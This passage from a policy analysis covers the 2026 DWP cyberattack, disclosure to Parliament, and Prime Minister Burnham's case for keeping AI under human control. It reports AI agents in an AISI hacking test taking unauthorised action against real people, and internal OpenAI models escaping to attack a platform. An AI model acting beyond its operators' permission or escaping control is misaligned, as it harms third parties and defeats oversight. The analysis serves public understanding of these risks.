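The Ministry of Justice handled a similar problem differently in 2025. On 23 April its Legal Aid Agency discovered an attack on the online services lawyers use to record their work and get paid. On 19 May the minister Sarah Sackman told the Commons that there were limits to what she could share during the investigation, but that the government wanted "to be as transparent as possible with Parliament", according to Parallel Parliament's *Legal Aid Agency* (2025). By then the ministry had found that the attack was more extensive than it first thought and that the attackers had taken a large amount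 of legal aid applicants' personal data.

Sackman's statement came 26 days after the agency discovered the attack. The same interval would give DWP until 22 December to make a statement. In a written answer at the end of 2025, also on Parallel Parliament, Sackman said that the ministry had published a notice to reach as many potentially affected people as possible. A public notice is quick and helps when an organisation does not have everyone's current address, but someone who applied for legal aid years ago might never see it.

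Neither case involved a promise to reveal everything. McFadden could have said that DWP would publish the number of people affected once investigators were confident of it, and the cost in its next annual accounts, without helping attackers. He refused to commit to publishing either figure, just as he did with more sensitive details, and this made his security argument seem to cover more than it did.

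He also can't withhold everything if the attackers took personal data. Data protection law requires an organisation to tell the Information Commissioner about a breach that puts people at risk within 72 hours of learning of it. If the risk is high, the organisation must also tell the people affected without undue delay. There are exceptions, including for national security, but a general worry about future attackers would not normally justify not telling claimants.

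Even details of how attackers got in can become safe to publish. In March 2024, less than five months after it was attacked, the British Library released a review that identified a remote-access server without a second login check as the likely way in. By then the library was rebuilding its systems, so the information was of little use for attacking it again, but other organisations could use it to check their own servers.

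MPs have other ways to examine information that has to stay secret. In February, the government gave the Public Accounts Committee its list of legacy systems on the understanding that the committee would keep it private. The Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members can see classified material, oversees GCHQ and therefore the NCSC. It could examine the evidence for the claim that AI was used and tell the public whether it found that evidence convincing, without revealing it.

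### What MPs said

Helen Whately, the Conservative shadow Work and Pensions Secretary, told McFadden that DWP had flagged cyber security as a high risk in its annual report. He replied that he had raised the subject internally the week before, according to KBY Technologies' summary of The Register.

It was not a strong answer. "The week before" was the week of the attack, and it is unclear from KBY's summary whether McFadden raised the issue before or after DWP noticed the intruders. If he raised it before, perhaps because of the NCSC's warning on 24 November, the department had about two days to act; otherwise, he was only responding to the attack. He could have pointed to the programme to replace DWP's riskiest software, which was at least a plan to reduce the risk Whately described.

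Her criticism has limits. A high rating does not in itself show that the department neglected its defences. The Conservatives were in government until July 2024, including when departments cut their security programmes to pay for other things. McFadden's record is also relevant because he was the minister for government cyber security until DSIT took over the role in 2025.

Other MPs mostly asked about the attack's effects. The Conservative Andrew Snowden asked about its cost, the Liberal Democrat Steve Darling about missed payments, and Plaid Cymru's Ann Davies about self-employed claimants. All three got replies within a week, but only Davies received much new information.

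These questions were sensible, because MPs hear from constituents who can't pay their rent and have little use for a technical account of the intrusion. But the questions did not test the claim that the attack was AI-enabled. Kemi Badenoch challenged the government's emphasis on AI by saying that humans had carried out the attack, and Ben Spencer was pressing departments about the AI models they use themselves.

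Select committees are better placed to examine the details, since they can question officials for hours and ask for documents. The Liaison Committee soon moved on from the attack, but the Public Accounts Committee has more information to draw on. It had named cyber security and AI as subjects it wanted to explore with DWP at its October 2025 session, according to the transcript on the UK Parliament website, and officials gave it detailed figures that day.

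The committee could ask DWP whether the attackers used any of the 36 most critical pieces of old technology that the department had said it would deal with in 2025-26. A yes-or-no answer would reveal little to an attacker if DWP had since fixed or disconnected them. MPs could learn from it whether the department had been too slow or had chosen the wrong systems to fix first.

### The delayed National Cyber Action Plan

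Downing Street also promised to publish a National Cyber Action Plan on 9 December, calling it a "generational upgrade" to the country's defences. The plan is mainly meant to protect the wider economy from criminals and hostile states, unlike the similarly named Government Cyber Action Plan of January 2026.

The plan predated the DWP attack. It came up in the Commons in December 2025 and again in March 2026, in an exchange reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Cyber-threats* (2026). Martin reports that the government repeatedly delayed the plan, and that his publication reported the 9 December date before Downing Street announced it. As of 1 December, officials were still aiming for that date.

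Some of the money Downing Street mentioned alongside the plan also predated the announcement. The Budget had put £500 million towards testing advanced AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review. Downing Street did not say how the £500 million would be divided or whether any of it would go to departments such as DWP.

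The national plan could still help DWP indirectly, for example by improving security at its software suppliers. It is unlikely to draw much on the inquiries into the attack, because ministers announced them only nine days before the plan was due.

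## Does the attack support Burnham's case for keeping humans in control of AI?

The attack supports only part of Burnham's case. If ministers are right that the attackers used AI, then people used AI to do harm, which one of the four principles he put to MPs is about preventing. But he mainly warned that AI could improve faster than people can control it, and the attack is not evidence for that. Nothing ministers have published suggests that the AI acted against its users' wishes.

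### What the AI Security Institute told him

Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell (2026), who lead the AI Security Institute (AISI), gave the warning in their four-page *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, dated 29 November. Downing Street published the letter the next day.

De Zoete and Burnikell wrote that AI companies now use AI to help build their next models, and that there is evidence this speeds up development. A better model can then help more with the next. In the extreme case, called recursive self-improvement, AI would build more capable AI without human involvement. They called it "highly uncertain" how far the process would go.

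They were also "highly uncertain" about their main conclusion, that AI's capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, quotes their statement that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Self quotes their final warning, that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration "may only become available once it is already under way".

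That last point is a fair reason to prepare early, since waiting for proof could mean waiting too long. It also makes the forecast hard to test. If the evidence would only arrive late, its absence today does little to support or undermine the forecast, and governments have to rely heavily on the judgement of the forecasters.

The best-known figure in the letter comes from Anthropic. Constantin reports that the company said its own models, under human supervision, led 26% of its research in August. Campbell (2026) covered the figure in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* when the company released it in September. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes it as one of three kinds of measurement, along with how well people oversee the company's AI agents and how the company divides up its computing power.

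The 26% is a share of the work, so it doesn't directly measure how much faster research goes. If it is a share of working time, and AI did its part instantly while people did the rest at their old pace, the whole job would take 74% as long and research would go about 35% faster. That is a big gain for a company but far from AI building its successor alone. The real effect could be larger, because AI also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, because people have to check its work.

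The figure on oversight matters more for an argument about control, and for that figure outsiders depend on what companies choose to release. Byrne told Burnham at the hearing that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe.

Burnham sounded more certain than the passages he read from the letter, which say only that AI "could" outpace control. He told MPs that "we're at the tipping point". After reading out the passage on recursive self-improvement, he added that the prospect seemed to have "come a lot closer in recent months". Reuters attributed those words to AISI, but the Liaison Committee's transcript shows them as his own comment.

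### The four principles and the Manchester Compact

Burnham offered MPs four principles to start a conversation about global rules. The last column of the table is a judgement about how much each principle could do against an attack like the one on DWP.

| Principle | What Burnham wants | Use against a similar attack |
|---|---|---|
| Control | AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in | Little, if the AI is doing what the attacker wants |
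| Transparency | Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly | Some, if a developer can see the misuse |
| Independent verification | Outside experts check how developers manage risks, possibly from inside the labs | Some, if they test the safeguards against hacking |
| AI for good | Developers aim for public benefit and keep models away from "bad actors" | The most, if the attackers needed a model that someone could have withheld |

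The principle that gave Burnham his headline, human control, is therefore the one with least to do with DWP.

Burnham wants the G20 to turn the principles into a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency in 2027. According to the Prime Minister's Office, AISI will publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, where Britain takes over. He also offered AISI's expertise to other countries and set up a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

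The announcement contained no draft of the compact and no explanation of how to enforce it. G20 leaders normally agree joint statements by consensus, and these have no legal force. The group's advantage is that its members include the United States, China and Russia.

The leaders are due to meet in Manchester in November 2027. The Straits Times reported that Burnham accepted the world could not wait until then to act. In *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, Barker (2026) thought Burnham's timeline could "shift dramatically", judging by his first four months in office.

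### Misuse and loss of control

Misuse means a person uses AI to do harm, and the AI does more or less what that person wants. Loss of control means an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it, and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. AISI lists "cyber misuse" and "control" as separate research areas. In a 2025 letter about the institute, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, similarly distinguished between malicious people misusing models and risks that come "from the models themselves".

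Preventing people from misusing AI can even make it harder to keep AI under human control, and vice versa. A model that obeys its user perfectly is easy to control but also ideal for a criminal. To stop the criminal, the developer has to train the model to refuse some of its users. Evidence that people had successfully directed an AI agent against DWP would therefore show that the agent followed instructions.

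There are better examples of AI acting without permission. The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 test in which the institute gave AI agents a hacking challenge. AISI ran the challenge 122 times across several models, with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. In 10 of those runs, or about 8%, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

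This was a limited loss of control, since AISI had removed some of the protections and people soon stopped the agents. But the agents did something their operators had not asked for, and no official account of the DWP attack describes AI doing so there.

A victim may not be able to tell whether an attack came from criminals or from an AI acting on its own. In the same month, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack. Days later, OpenAI revealed that its own models were responsible, according to *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Until then, Hugging Face could reasonably have suspected criminals.

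The public evidence does not completely rule out something similar at DWP, but it is unlikely if McFadden had good grounds for calling the attack "deliberate and malicious". If a company's AI agent had strayed into the department's systems, the attack would be strong evidence for Burnham's main warning.

Misuse and loss of control can still have a common cause. Skill at breaking into networks makes a model useful to criminals, and would also help it escape the restricted environment where its developer tests it. If such skills improve faster than safeguards, both dangers grow. The DWP attack may be a sign that skills are outpacing safeguards, but it is a weak one, because the NCSC was mostly seeing attackers use cheap models to exploit old weaknesses. Slow repairs by defenders would explain that just as well as a sudden jump in AI capability.

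### Did Burnham connect the attack to loss of control?

Burnham raised both subjects in one session but did not say that the attack showed AI escaping human control. He answered the first question about DWP, then separately told the chair that he had "something significant to say about AI" and asked whether to say it then or later.

Byrne put the two together in a single question, asking about defending the country against AI-enabled attacks and about AI systems advancing "faster than our ability to keep them safe". Burnham replied by citing the AISI letter and then the NCSC's count of AI-assisted attacks, which he said related to DWP, and concluded, "So something is changing." He then moved on to the four principles. He used both the attack and the warning about control to argue that AI was changing quickly, but he did not offer one as proof of the other.

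Downing Street came closer to an explicit link. In its press release, it promised more work to protect people in Britain and cited the DWP attack as "showing why this matters". "This" most naturally means protection at home, and the next few paragraphs are about cyber security, not recursive self-improvement. The claim is reasonable, but it follows several paragraphs on losing control of AI, so readers could easily take it to mean more.

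Burnham's policy also predates the attack. He said in September that AI would top the G20 agenda. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reports that he acknowledged in the Commons that month that AI posed "risks to national security", after the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within 10 years at more than 10%. The attack gave Burnham a vivid example at a convenient time, but he would probably have made much the same speech without it.

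### The best case for international rules

The DWP attack makes a stronger case for international rules on AI if the argument is about who can carry out a serious attack rather than about loss of control. In April, two ministers told business leaders that such attacks used to depend on a small number of highly skilled criminals, and that AI was becoming capable of work that "previously required rare expertise" (Kendall and Jarvis (2026), in *AI cyber threats*). If they are right, the number of capable attackers depends partly on what AI developers release and to whom.

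Most of those developers are abroad. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published about a week before the attack, notes that most of the leading models are made by American and Chinese firms outside Britain's jurisdiction. Chinese firms increasingly publish open-weight models, which are hard to control once anyone can download them. Safeguards for those models have to be in place before release, and a single country with lax rules could supply models to attackers everywhere. The country where a developer is based may therefore have more power than Britain to prevent an attack on DWP.

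Burnham and the committee, which Byrne chairs, each hold a version of this view. The committee wants an international convention on AI safety and has asked for evidence on how Britain could secure one in 2027. Burnham told Byrne that some people in the AI companies had also said intervention was needed.

The attack is weaker support for Burnham's case because nobody outside the investigation knows which model the DWP attackers used, if they used one. Better checks on customers might have stopped them if it was a commercial model, but no agreement in 2027 can take back a model they had already downloaded.

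### Would rules reach criminals and hostile states?

Criminals do not sign international agreements, and a hostile state may sign one and ignore it. No prominent critic is known to have raised this objection with Burnham in the days after the hearing. Kemi Badenoch came closest when she said that humans had carried out the DWP hack, but her remark was about blame, not the compact.

The rules would apply mainly to developers, which weakens the objection that attackers would ignore them. Governments similarly regulate the sale of explosive ingredients because shops usually obey the law, even though bombers won't.

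It is much stronger against rules that cover only the best commercial models. Downloadable models are only months behind on cyber tasks, so they would probably match the best models of November 2026 well before leaders met in Manchester a year later. Keeping the leading models from criminals would then help by giving defenders some months to fix their systems, but it would not prevent attacks. To do more, the compact would have to limit open releases too, and China would have to agree. A state able to train its own models could still do so in secret.

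### Should basic security come first?

This is the most persuasive reply on the evidence from DWP. The NCSC, the auditors and the Public Accounts Committee had all called for faster action on known weaknesses. The government can do that work without another country's permission, though none of the three was arguing against a compact.

There is also some urgency, since the NCSC has said Britain should be ready for an AI-powered attack on its critical infrastructure within two years. If a compact were agreed in November 2027, about half of that time would have passed before it took effect.

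But the government can put security first and still negotiate a compact, because the diplomats who would negotiate it are not the people who update DWP's servers. A well-defended benefits system also would not reduce the danger described in the AISI letter, which would begin inside an AI company.

### Does Britain need its own law?

Several groups in Parliament already wanted binding domestic rules before the attack. *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026) reported that in September the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an oversight body "with teeth" to regulate the whole AI supply chain. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that Britain has no legislative framework for the safety of the most advanced AI. It listed ten gaps, including the lack of any legal power to access models, make companies report incidents or halt a release.

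More than 70 MPs and peers went further, asking Burnham to back Alex Sobel's proposed ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), but the government said this was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Sobel, an MP, was on the committee that questioned Burnham on 30 November.

Ritchie argues in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that Labour should keep its 2024 manifesto promise of binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful models. Ritchie accepts that the promise was based on abilities that were then hypothetical, but thinks models now have them. Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that by October the government was still struggling to agree how far rules should go.

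The best evidence for a law is that AI companies can currently refuse to have their models tested. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined in September to submit its latest model to AISI for testing. AISI depends on voluntary cooperation, so it could not require Anthropic to take part. Burnham's principle of independent verification would have the same problem unless some country made verification compulsory, and Britain would find it easier to ask other countries to do this if it had done so first.

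A British law would have limits too. A foreign company could keep its model out of Britain to avoid the rules, and attackers could still use it from elsewhere. Byrne's committee recognises this and wants both domestic law and a convention. It also proposes criminalising the misuse of models. That would have added little here, because breaking into DWP's systems is already a crime under the Computer Misuse Act 1990.

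A legal duty to report incidents could have helped more. If the DWP attackers used a commercial model, its developer could have been required to look for signs of misuse and tell the British authorities promptly, perhaps before the department noticed anything. Burnham's principle of transparency is similar, but under the compact, companies would follow it voluntarily until governments wrote it into law.
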